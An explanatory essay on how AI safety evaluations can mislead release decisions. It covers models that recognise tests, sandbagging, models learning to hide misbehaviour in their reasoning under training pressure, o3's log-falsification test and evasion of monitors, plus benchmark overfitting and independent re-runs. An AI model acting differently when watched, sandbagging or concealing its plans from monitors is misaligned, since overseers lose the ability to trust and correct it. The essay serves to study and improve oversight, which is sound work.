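Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that compared six models' behaviour on a safety test called "Respecting warnings" with their behaviour in similar situations from anonymised Codex records. All six respected warnings *less* often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models wrote that they were in an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of cases in real use.

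Hsu and Arnesen think a model's belief about the test's purpose mattered more than whether it noticed the test. When models correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they instead inferred that they should resist prompt injection (text that an attacker plants in a file or web page to take control of an agent), they succeeded only 22.8% of the time. This may be because a model looking for planted instructions mistakes a genuine warning for one and ignores it.

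The evidence is limited because it covers only six models and the test cases only approximately matched real ones. The warnings that led models to the wrong guess might also have been less clear, which could lower the success rate regardless of what the model believed. Still, OpenAI reports experimental support for an effect of the test's perceived purpose, and the gap was in the same direction for all six models.

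#### What this does to a gate

Suppose Heron's developer requires it to respect warnings at least 80% of the time, and Heron scores 60% in the test. If its gap is the same size as one of those in the study, its real rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. Heron would fail the gate, but if its real rate is 80% or higher, that would be a false alarm. Bad alignment results do stop releases, as GPT-6.1 Astra's did, so a false alarm can keep a developer from releasing a sound model.

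The developer can't correct the score by adding a fixed amount, because the gap varied so much between models. It also can't assume that the next alignment test's score will be wrong in the same direction. A model that correctly guesses the purpose of a deception test might behave better than it does in ordinary work. The error depends on what the model guesses, which may differ between tests and between runs of the same test.

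However, models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in real use. The test could therefore help a developer decide which of several checkpoints to develop further, even though its scores were too low. It is less useful for checking a model against a fixed limit, which requires accurate scores and not just the right ranking. Even the ranking is doubtful when two models' scores are close. For example, if Heron scores 60% and its predecessor 50%, but those scores are too low by 10 and 35 points respectively, Heron looks better in the test but respects warnings less often in real use (70% of the time, compared with 85%).

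### When awareness leaves a test inconclusive

Anthropic treats evaluation awareness as an unsolved problem. Kumari writes in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the company's 2026 risk report says models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. Models may also understand the monitoring around them better than researchers think, which would weaken confidence that models can't exploit gaps in that monitoring.

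Anthropic also discusses sandbagging in the report, where a model deliberately does badly on a dangerous-capability test. A person might have told it to, or it might choose to, for example to improve its chances of deployment or reduce the monitoring it faces. Anthropic wants its safety argument to allow for this possibility, but does not claim that its models have sandbagged on the tests behind a release.

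Its first response is to make tests more realistic by starting from real internal transcripts and adding working infrastructure. It also calls for evidence that doesn't depend on realistic tests, such as monitoring after deployment. Monitoring can catch behaviour that a test missed, but monitoring of a public release begins after the decision to release. It can inform that decision only if the developer has already used the model internally for work similar to what customers will do.

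Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and found no flagrant misalignment, according to the model's February 2026 system card. But the model's output so often included statements that it was being tested that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Anthropic relied on other evidence when it released the model that month.

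The effect of an inconclusive result like this depends on the gate's rule. If the gate requires a convincing pass, the model has to wait for a better test. If it only requires that nobody has raised an alarm, the model goes through, and an alarm is less likely when the test is more obvious. A developer who wants outside testing to matter should state in advance what happens when the testers can't reach a conclusion.

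#### Less talk about tests

A fall in how often models say they are being tested doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that Apollo found such statements in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% from a version of GPT-5.5. These percentages alone don't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol recognised fewer tests or recognised as many and wrote about it less.

Some evidence suggests that models hold information about tests that they don't express. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) studied 11 small and medium-sized models. Manek used a probe, a simple calculation on a model's internal activity, to look for a difference between descriptions of tests and descriptions of real deployment. Manek also asked each model directly which kind it was reading.

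In the smallest Llama model, the probe scored 0.873 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the model's own answers were right only 51% of the time. The probe usually did better than direct questions in the other models too. But the two scores measure different things, and Manek reports the probe's result from its best-performing layer, which favours the probe. Even when a probe finds a difference, that difference may not affect the model's behaviour.

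Manek's results also suggest that awareness does not always grow with model size. In one family, Gemma 2, the probe's score fell from 0.756 in the smallest model to 0.586 in the largest. These models are much weaker than the ones developers now put through late-stage tests, so the pattern may not hold for those.

Training can also change how aware a model is that it is being tested. In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo says that some of the alignment training in the work on o3 at least doubled this awareness. Training a model to behave well in artificial dilemmas may also teach it to recognise them.

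### Training on the visible reasoning

Most of these measurements rely on a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and answers alone. For example, if Heron deletes a file, its reasoning may show whether it misunderstood an instruction or was trying to hide something.

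The reasoning is good evidence only if training hasn't rewarded the model for making it look good. Suppose that during reinforcement learning, an automatic grader reads Heron's reasoning and takes marks off whenever it finds a plan to deceive. Heron can then get better marks either by giving up the plan or by carrying it out without writing it down, because the grader can't tell the difference.

OpenAI found in 2025 that its reasoning models often wrote openly in their reasoning that they planned to misbehave, with thoughts such as "Let's hack", and that another model could detect such thoughts. But when researchers applied strong supervision directly to the reasoning, models could learn to hide their intentions while continuing to misbehave.

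Training on the signal a test measures contaminates the test. Suppose a model called Heron deceives its supervisor in 10 of 100 office tasks and reveals the plan in its reasoning every time, so a monitor flags all ten. The developer then trains Heron on the monitor's flags, and afterward the monitor flags only two tasks. Heron may now deceive its supervisor in two tasks, or it may still do so in ten and reveal the plan in only two. If the developer's limit is five flagged tasks, Heron passes in both cases.

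The ambiguity can arise even when nobody grades the reasoning directly. In one test from OpenAI's metagaming study, o3 could falsify a log to avoid a penalty. Between a late stage of capability training and release, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI could not yet say whether the model had learned to act well for good reasons or had learned not to write down its thoughts about oversight. The model did act better in that test, but it is unclear how far this would carry over to situations where it believes nobody is checking.

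#### Accidental exposure

OpenAI has a policy against grading models' reasoning during training, but accidentally broke it. In 2026, a new automated system found that graders had seen the reasoning in some training runs for models that were already public. These included GPT-5.4 Thinking, several of the faster "Instant" models and two "mini" models, but not GPT-5.5. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI reports finding no clear loss in how well monitors could read the models' reasoning, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

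OpenAI showed a draft of its post to Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned. Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* says that OpenAI changed the post to address the most important criticisms. This was a useful outside check on OpenAI's claims, but it came too late to inform the release decisions. Anyone who had used the models' reasoning as evidence for those decisions did not know that training might have made it less reliable.

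Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for accidentally training against its models' chain of thought more than once, but notes that the company's risk report did not rely much on being able to monitor that reasoning. The mistakes therefore did less damage to Anthropic's stated safety argument than they would have done to that of a developer that relied heavily on monitoring. The problem is hard to detect from outside. The article praises OpenAI for apparently avoiding it, but OpenAI had the same problem and needed an automated search of its own training runs to find it.

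#### Can models control what they write?

*Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* (Shivam) describes some reassuring evidence from early 2026. In a study by OpenAI and several universities, researchers gave 13 reasoning models more than 13,000 tasks with instructions about how to reason, such as avoiding certain words. The models followed these instructions in only 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. Models that so rarely control their reasoning when asked would probably struggle to hide a plan.

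But training can stop a model from mentioning its plans without any deliberate control by the model, just as it can instil any other habit that is rewarded. The study also covered no models newer than GPT-5.2, and later results are worse. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's own pre-deployment tests, several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. OpenAI reports, in documents quoted by thezvi, that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The newer model was also better at evading monitors in some tests, so its true rate of awareness may have risen by more than those signs suggest.

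According to its account from November, OpenAI's stage reviews now include evaluations of how well monitors can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, both during training and before deployment. If monitors do poorly, reviewers should give less weight to reasoning that shows no sign of bad behaviour in the alignment tests.

### Setting a limit on test recognition

OpenAI's September 2026 guidance, which recommended setting blocking limits on test recognition, also advised developers to hide a model's reasoning from automated graders during training, according to The Indian Express.

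An alignment test could also limit how often the model recognises it as a test, much as a capability test can have a maximum cheating rate. Suppose Heron must behave well in at least 95% of the office tasks and may mention the possibility of a test in no more than 10%. It behaves well in 97% but mentions a test in 35%. The developer would treat the 97% as unproven and keep the gate closed until it had a more convincing set of tasks.

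Whether a limit on recognition blocked a test would depend heavily on how the developer measured recognition. On the first measure in Williams and colleagues' study, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 identified nearly all the standard tests as tests, so a 10% limit would have blocked every one. The same limit on metagaming would have let some through. Comparing the rate with that in real conversations probably makes more sense than a fixed limit, since GPT-5.2 mistook about 5% of those conversations for tests.

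A limit also gives developers a reason to lower the number they measure. They could do so honestly, by making tasks more realistic or keeping test scenarios out of the training data. But training Heron to stop mentioning tests would also lower the number, and would leave the developer worse off, with a model that still recognises tests but no longer reveals it. The rule against showing graders the reasoning removes the most direct way for this to happen, but the ambiguous result from o3's log test suggests that other ways remain.

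A developer that kept Heron's score but discarded the 35 runs in which it mentioned a test would probably be left with a biased sample of 65, as METR was after it discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. If Heron mostly becomes suspicious when a task offers a strong temptation, the discarded runs would be the most demanding tests. The developer would learn more by recording what Heron thought each of the 35 tasks was testing, then rebuilding those tasks without the clues and rerunning them.

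## Held-out tests and limits on repeated attempts

Rebuilding a doubtful test and running it again is sensible, but it also gives the model another chance to pass by luck. Suppose an unsafe version of Heron has a 10% chance of passing the alignment test on each attempt. If the attempts are independent,

chance of at least one pass in n attempts = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

If an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing a test on each independent attempt, its chance of passing at least once is 27% over three attempts, 65% over ten and 88% over twenty. To keep the chance over ten attempts to 10%, the developer would need a test that an unsafe model passes only about 1% of the time.

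Repetition weakens the gate this much only if one pass is enough. If the developer ran the test ten times and required at least six passes, the same unsafe model would get through about 0.015% of the time, making the gate much stronger than a single run would.

The attempts may not be independent. If the test can't detect Heron's flaw at all, Heron passes every time. Correlation between results weakens a stop-on-fail battery, but it makes retries less dangerous, because a model that failed once will probably fail again. However, developers usually change the model between attempts, which makes the results partly independent. They may also learn from each failure what the test detects.

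### Choosing among private variants

The best-documented example of developers choosing among many attempts comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that measures user preference, not safety. Visitors type a prompt, see replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million of these contests in *The Leaderboard Illusion* and found that some companies had tested many private variants of a model before publishing the score of one. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for vision.

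The leaderboard gives each model a strength, π, and estimates the chance that model A beats model B as π_A / (π_A + π_B). The estimate assumes that the votes are a fair sample of each model's results. If a developer tests several variants and publishes only the best, the published score partly reflects luck and will be too high on average.

Singh and colleagues, several of whom work for Cohere, a company with models on the leaderboard, tried this themselves. Two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

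LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputes the size of the effect in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. Singh and colleagues had also run a simulation in which testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points, but LMArena objects that they chose the spread of scores arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to disappear as new votes come in. It adds that any company may test variants, and that the scores of the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals.

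The overlap is a good reason not to conclude that one copy was better, but it doesn't remove the selection problem. Identical models' scores vary by chance, so a developer can pick whichever copy scored higher. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, made a similar complaint about LMArena's first reply, which stressed that LMArena publishes only the released model's score. Under that rule, a company can still test dozens of models and release the one with the highest score.

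LMArena also argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This argument is fair if the variants really differ, though the winning variant may be best only at pleasing Arena voters.

New votes can gradually correct a lucky score on a leaderboard, but a release decision comes before the new evidence arrives. Suppose Heron's developer has 27 variants that each behave well in 93% of situations, and requires a score of at least 95% on a 400-task test. Each variant has only about a 7% chance of passing by luck, but the chance that at least one passes is roughly 85%.

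Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score, including those of private variants, and limiting how many variants a company can test at once, perhaps to three. LMArena committed to neither. It said that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until that model had collected another 2,000 votes. For a safety gate, limiting the total number of attempts would be more useful than limiting simultaneous ones, because a developer allowed three variants at once could still test three new ones every week.

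### The reusable holdout

Developers can also fit a model to a held-out test without seeing any of its items. If they keep each change that raises the score and drop each change that lowers it, the model gradually becomes suited to those particular items.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) show in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that reusing held-out data can make a useless classifier look accurate. They generated 10,000 random attributes and a set of random labels unrelated to them, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst picked 500 attributes that seemed to predict the labels in both the training data and the held-out data, then combined them into a classifier. On the same held-out data, the classifier appeared to be right more than 63% of the time.

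Their solution, called Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the held-out data. For Heron's alignment test, it would work as follows.

1. The developer gets a set of practice tasks to study freely. Only the program has access to the held-out tasks.
2. The developer submits a version of Heron and a rule that gives each task a score from 0 to 1, such as 1 for good behaviour and 0 for bad.
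3. The program calculates Heron's average score on both sets. It compares the gap between them with a threshold, say four percentage points, to which it has added a little random noise.
4. If the gap is below the threshold, the program returns the practice score. The developer learns only that the held-out score is close to it.
5. If the gap is above the threshold, the program returns the held-out score with fresh noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
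6. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

If Heron scores 96% on the practice tasks and 94% on the held-out ones, the developer will probably get 96% back. If a later version scores 98% and 85%, the developer might get 84.7%, and a budget of ten would fall to nine. The noise comes from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical and usually gives values near zero. The noise makes it hard to work out Heron's result on any one task by combining many answers.

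The budget falls only when the two scores differ noticeably, so a developer that doesn't overfit can ask a great many questions. In the random-data experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result. In another experiment, where 20 attributes really were related to the labels, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

However, a gate would have to allow for the threshold. Step 4 returned 96%, but the held-out score could be only about 92%, so a developer that wants a held-out score of at least 95% should require about 99% on the practice tasks.

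#### Which assumptions fail?

The mathematical guarantee requires a very large test. Suppose Heron's developer wants to ask 100 questions with a budget of ten and have 95% confidence that every answer is within five percentage points of the truth. The main theorem's formula would require about 55 million held-out tasks. Dwork and colleagues don't intend these constants for direct use, and their experiment worked with 10,000 held-out examples and looser settings. But even 10,000 is far more than an expert test could have if each task took a biologist several hours.

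The guarantee also assumes that the held-out items are independent random draws from the situations that matter. Test designers usually write safety tasks deliberately, often as variations on a few ideas, and nobody has a random sample of future attempts to build a bioweapon. If the tasks leave out an important kind of misuse, the score Thresholdout reports can be accurate for those tasks but provide little information about that misuse.

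The method works with an average of separate item scores, so it suits a few hundred office tasks but not a study lasting several weeks in which biologists change their approach according to what the model does. It also helps little when the practice tasks are clearly easier than the held-out ones, because nearly every question would then show a large gap between the two sets and the budget would soon run out.

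Dwork and colleagues also describe SparseValidate, which gives only yes-or-no answers and limits both the total number of questions and the number of "yes" answers. This is closer to how a gate works and reveals less about the test items. But if an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing on each attempt, it has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, even if the developer learns nothing from the failures.

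### Practice and hidden prompts in AILuminate

MLCommons, a non-profit association that runs AI benchmarks, uses a simpler form of secrecy. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes its benchmark of 24,000 prompts meant to draw harmful replies from a chatbot in 12 categories, from violent crime to indiscriminate weapons. Leaked prompts would tend to make a model look safer than it is.

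MLCommons randomly divided the prompts into a practice set and an official set of 12,000 each. It publishes a tenth of the practice set and provides the rest on request. The official set decides the grade, and MLCommons keeps it confidential. It can also move reserve prompts into the official set to check for overfitting.

The random division makes the two scores comparable. If Heron gives harmful replies to 1% of practice prompts and 3% of official ones, the gap is unlikely to be because the official prompts are harder. With 12,000 prompts in each set and rates like these, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 0.4 percentage points. For a single category, with 1,000 prompts in each set, that threshold rises to about 1.2 points, so a small amount of overfitting could go unnoticed.

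Similar scores on the practice and official sets are less informative. The same three suppliers wrote the prompts for both, so training a model on the practice set may also raise its score on the unseen official set. The improvement may not extend to prompts from people who write differently. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval used a program that adapts its prompts to the model it is attacking. Within five steps, the effectiveness of its prompts rose from 8% to 78%. A fixed set of prompts can't measure resistance to that kind of attack, even if every prompt stays secret.

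MLCommons grades each reply with several language models, and it also keeps secret which models it uses and how it combines their grades. If it disclosed this, a developer could use the same models to filter Heron's replies and get a perfect score without making Heron perfectly safe.

These graders are nevertheless the largest source of error that Ghosh and colleagues have observed. MLCommons designed them to miss as few harmful replies as possible, so they wrongly flag many harmless ones. For some models, the error range covers more than one of the five grades, which run from Poor to Excellent. Most grades depend on a comparison with a reference system that the same graders judged, which removes some but not all of the error.

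### Rewording public tests for the EU Code

A tester without a secret set of prompts can change public ones. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) took this approach to the four main risks in the EU's Code of Practice, testing 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. The project comes from EuroSafeAI and several universities, not the European Commission.

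Each model first answers the original items. The pipeline grades these answers but leaves them out of the final score, because the model may have seen the items in training. It then makes four kinds of change to the items, such as paraphrasing a request, switching between formal and casual language, or asking the model to reconsider its answer. Finally, another language model places the request in a simulated job, with instructions, documents and some pressure to complete the task. The final score averages the results for the changed items and the simulated jobs, and a higher score means safer behavior.

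| Model | Original items (not counted) | Reworded items | Simulated jobs | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.8 | 85.0 | 90.7 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.9 | 79.3 | 88.1 | 65.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 79.4 | 78.5 | 66.2 | 50.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 72.1 | 69.0 | 51.5 | 30.8 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 47.7 | 51.1 | 38.5 | 16.2 |

Rewording the items had little effect. No model's score fell by more than about three points, and four models did slightly better. If the models had mainly memorised the exact wording of the public items, their scores would probably have fallen further. But a model trained to refuse a particular request may also refuse a paraphrase of it, so these results don't rule out contamination.

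The simulated jobs changed scores much more. Compared with scores on the original items, the changes ranged from a drop of about 21 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro to a gain of eight points for GPT-5.6 Sol. Eleven models scored lower and seven scored higher.

Contamination can't explain all of this, because the simulated jobs also change the pressure on the model to comply. For example, Llama 4 Maverick refused to help create propaganda against feminist movements when asked directly, but agreed in the simulated job. The job's instructions told it to work without ethical constraints, which probably made it less likely to refuse. The models that improved might have been more careful in a realistic setting or found the setting suspicious.

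The worst-case column takes each item's lowest score across all the changed versions, then averages those scores. It was 15 to 37 points below the ordinary average, but some of this fall would occur even if the changes had no effect. If a model answers safely 90% of the time and its five answers to each item are independent, it will answer all five safely for only 59% of items. This is the same calculation as for retries, except that an attacker makes the attempts. The worst case is therefore a useful guide to what a persistent attacker might achieve, but weak evidence that the original benchmark leaked.

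The changes can also alter what an item tests. One person compared 96 changed items with the originals and judged that 83% still tested the same harm, but only 67% of the manipulation items did. A developer could reduce this problem by having people check every item before using it in a gate, though that would take much more work.

Emmerson and colleagues publish their code and data, so the changed items could leak as easily as the originals did. A developer using this method for a gate would have to generate new versions for each test and keep them private until after the test.

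### Training for a known task

Hidden or reworded items don't stop a developer from preparing for the *kind* of task in a test. Suppose everyone knows that Heron's alignment test covers deceiving a supervisor and switching off a monitor. The developer concentrates its training on those two problems and neglects a third, using passwords without permission. Heron then behaves well in 97% of the tested tasks but only 70% of the password tasks. No item has leaked, and the 97% may be accurate, but it doesn't measure how Heron behaves with passwords.

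Singh and colleagues found some evidence of this kind of specialisation. They trained three versions of a small model that differed only in how much of the training data came from Chatbot Arena. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, the model's win rate against a rival rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70% Arena data. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and doesn't represent the live leaderboard. Some of the gain could also have come from repeated prompts, but it clearly didn't extend to MMLU.

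In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026) model the problem as a game. An evaluator announces how it will choose and score tasks, and a developer then trains a model to get the highest expected score. Each task has a certain importance to society, but the evaluator knows only some of the tasks. Truong and colleagues prove that if the evaluator publishes a fixed list that leaves some tasks out, it can't guarantee that the developer will build the model best for society.

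They recommend that the evaluator keep its list private and pick tasks from it at random. If Heron's developer thinks that password tasks might come up, it has a reason to train for them, even if the evaluator hasn't thought of them. Secrecy can therefore encourage the developer to train more broadly than the evaluator could openly demand.

How well a random draw of test tasks works depends on what the developer believes about the test. In the simplest version, where the evaluator picks one task, the loss to society is at most 4B × D. B is the most that any task's score can vary between models, and D measures how far the developer's beliefs about the test differ from the tasks' real importance, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. Since the loss can never exceed B, this bound is useful only when D is below 0.25. For example, if the developer correctly guesses that the evaluator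 knows nothing about passwords, a random draw gives it no reason to train for them.

The developer in this model wants a high average score, but a developer facing a gate needs only to pass. If the evaluator picks one of Heron's three problems at random, the developer could ignore passwords and still have about a two-thirds chance of passing. With three independent draws and no penalty for failure, the chance of passing at least once rises to about 96%. Random selection is therefore effective in a gate only if retries are limited.

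Each test also reveals some of the evaluator's tasks. Using more tasks makes a score less noisy, but the developer learns more about what to expect in the next test. Truong and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators keep looking for gaps in their tests, using reports of failures in real use and regular reviews of what the tests cover. The faster an evaluator fills these gaps, the more it can safely reveal.

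They tested this in a simulation based on 48 models' results on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. The simulated evaluator initially knew about only four of eight skills. The developer specialised more and more over 200 rounds when the evaluator never added tasks for the missing skills, but specialisation rose and then fell when the evaluator corrected the gaps. The developers were simulated too, so the experiment illustrates the theory but doesn't show how real companies would respond. New tasks can also be slow to arrive, and Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a public collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years.

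### What secrecy cannot do

Secrecy can't stop a model from recognising a test, even one whose tasks it has never seen before.

Hidden items may also stop being hidden once a tester uses them, because a developer that runs the model on its own servers can record every item the tester sends. Singh and colleagues point out that companies serving their models to Chatbot Arena this way can collect all the prompts those models receive. Cohere collected 5.9% of the prompts with one variant on the leaderboard and 19.4% with three. This matters because prompts recur. Of those Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

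A single official run of AILuminate on a developer's servers could likewise expose all 12,000 hidden prompts. The developer might never train on them deliberately, but they could still end up in the data for a later model. Contracts can forbid the developer from keeping or using the prompts, though the tester may have no way to check. Running the model on hardware that the developer doesn't control would be safer, if the developer is willing to hand over the model. (Who should run a hidden test is a separate question.)

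Secrecy also makes a bad test harder to correct. OpenZeppelin could find the false vulnerabilities in EVMbench because the items were public. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that private benchmarks can reduce public accountability for this reason.

AILuminate's published prompts partly solve this problem. If MLCommons chose the 1,200 public prompts at random, outsiders can use them to estimate the quality of the prompts they can't see. For example, if they found that 5% of the public prompts were faulty, the rate in the official set would probably be between about 4% and 6%. But outsiders can't check the secret graders in the same way, and the graders introduce more error than anything else Ghosh and colleagues observed. A developer that disputes its grade, or a customer that relies on it, therefore has to trust MLCommons about the graders.

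## Independent re-running and checks on the gate itself

People who can't inspect a secret test can ask someone else to run it again. The re-run is independent if the second party doesn't depend on the first tester's interests or infrastructure. The faults it can expose depend on what the second party changes.

### What each kind of re-run can expose

Suppose Heron behaves well in 97% of the 400 tasks in its alignment test, and an outside group wants to check the result.

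The group could rerun the tasks in the same environment, which mainly measures random error. With 400 tasks, chance alone would rarely separate the two scores by more than about two and a half points. A second score of 90% would suggest that the developer had been lucky or had published the best of several runs. Another 97% would show only that the result is repeatable, because a missing program, a leaked answer or a grader that accepts wrong answers would have the same effect both times.

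A repeatable result can still be wrong. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) used a language model to judge how well an AI agent handled 2,160 simulated requests from airline and retail customers. Given the same conversation twice, the judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's own check of the final database only 56.2% of the time. Human reviewers confirmed 11 cases in which the agent had changed data against the rules, for example by cancelling a booking it should have left alone. The judge passed at least ten of them, and running it again would have repeated most of its mistakes.

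The group could instead run the same tasks in an environment it built itself, preferably with a different grader. This could expose an open network connection or a grader that Heron has learned to exploit, but not answers that Heron memorised in training, because it could still reproduce them in the new environment.

To find those, the group would have to write new tasks. If Heron scored only 84% on them, it might have seen the original tasks, or the new ones might be harder. The group could check by giving both sets to an older model whose training ended before the original tasks existed. If that model did equally well on both, the new tasks probably aren't much harder.

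| Fault | Same items, same environment | Same items, new environment | New items, same environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Yes | Mixed with the effect of the environment | Mixed with the effect of the items |
| Developer published its best run | Often | Often | Often |
| Faulty environment | No | Yes | Rarely |
| Answers memorised in training | No | No | Yes |
| Grader the model has learned to satisfy | No | Yes, if the grader is different | Rarely |
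| Sandbagging | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes |

A group that changes everything at once can find out whether a score holds up, but if the score doesn't hold up, the group won't know why. To repair the test, the group has to change one part at a time.

### Two correct scores for GPT-6 Astra

A new environment can change a score a lot even if nobody has made a mistake. ARC-AGI-3, which tests capability rather than safety, is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, in which a model has to work out the rules and win in few moves. The software that connects a model to a test is called a harness, and it controls, among other things, what the model can remember between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's best scores in September 2026 as 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

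ARC Prize, which runs the test, uses its Standard harness for every developer's models. This harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features OpenAI designed, which keep the model's private reasoning between moves and condense long histories. At the highest reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter harness. With reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 35.2% and 96.7%, respectively.

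OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

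ARC Prize now reports both scores because the Standard harness compares models under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how many reports, including TNW's own, mixed the two by setting Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The comparable figure for Astra was 62.7%.

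Suppose a dangerous-capability test behaved like this and had a limit of 80%. Astra would set off the alarm with the Provider Adapter but stay well below the limit with the Standard harness, so an outside group using the Standard harness could dismiss a correct alarm in good faith. The higher score is the better guide for this kind of gate because users can turn on the same features, as OpenAI recommends. If the gate compares a new model with an older one, both need to be tested with the same harness.

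OpenAI investigated because GPT-5.6 Sol's score seemed too low for a model that did well at other games. A surprisingly low score on a bioweapons test might not get the same attention, since it would make the model easier to release.

### Which results to re-run

Re-running tests can be expensive. Astra's two best runs cost about $26,000 and $19,000, and the 12 runs in ARC Prize's full table cost roughly $360,000 in total. Repeating a test in which biologists work for several weeks also takes several more weeks of their time. Developers will therefore re-run only some tests, and they will be tempted to choose the ones with inconvenient results.

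If a test detects 90% of unsafe models and falsely flags 5% of safe ones, and a re-run's errors are independent of the first run's, the choice of which results to repeat has a large effect.

| Rule | Unsafe models detected | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One run only | 90% | 5% |
| Re-run failures, and let the second result decide | 81% | 0.25% |
| Re-run passes, and stop the model if either run fails | 99% | 9.75% |

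If a developer re-runs only failures, an unsafe model that was correctly flagged gets a second chance to pass, and unsafe models that passed the first time are never rechecked. That may be acceptable for a test with many false alarms. For a late-stage alignment test, where a pass leads to release, it makes more sense to re-run the passes. The developer should decide which results to re-run before seeing any of them. If the re-run uses the same items in the same environment, its errors won't be independent of the first run's, and detection will improve by less than the figures in the table.

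### What outside evaluators get

An outside group can re-run tests only as far as the developer's terms allow. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides these terms into access to the model, information about it, and time, and finds that evaluators often get too little of all three.

Most evaluators have black-box access: they can send prompts and read the replies, sometimes with the model's reasoning. Grey-box access also lets them see some of the model's internal calculations and train the model further on their own data. White-box access gives them full access to the model. Black-box access is enough to repeat a test or write new items, but it is weak against sandbagging because evaluators see only what the model produces. Further training can reveal abilities that the model doesn't otherwise show.

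How much outsiders learn about a developer's own tests also varies. OpenAI once told METR only that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. With full transcripts, outsiders could check whether a low score reflected a lack of ability or a broken tool. At the most open level of access that Charnock and colleagues describe, evaluators could query the training data under controlled conditions and look for leaked test items directly, instead of inferring a leak from a drop in scores.

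Time is often the tightest limit for outside evaluators. The UK's AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or re-run failed ones. In a week, they can mostly just run tests they already have, which limits how well they can check for leaks.

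The EU's Code of Practice calls for considerably more, describing at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Developers may change the model during that time, so evaluators should also run a short check on the version the developer plans to release. The Code also requires "appropriate" access and information but doesn't specify what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. Matching these levels to the Code's wording is their own interpretation.

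The US state of Illinois is due to require audits from 2028. An auditor could check only whether a developer followed its procedures, without re-running any tests.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how reviewing a developer's evidence differs from re-running its tests. For a review of a 2025 pilot report, METR received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. In 2026, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey. A reviewer with access to this evidence can judge whether it supports the developer's conclusion, but may need to re-run a test to find out whether it was faulty.

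#### Security against independence

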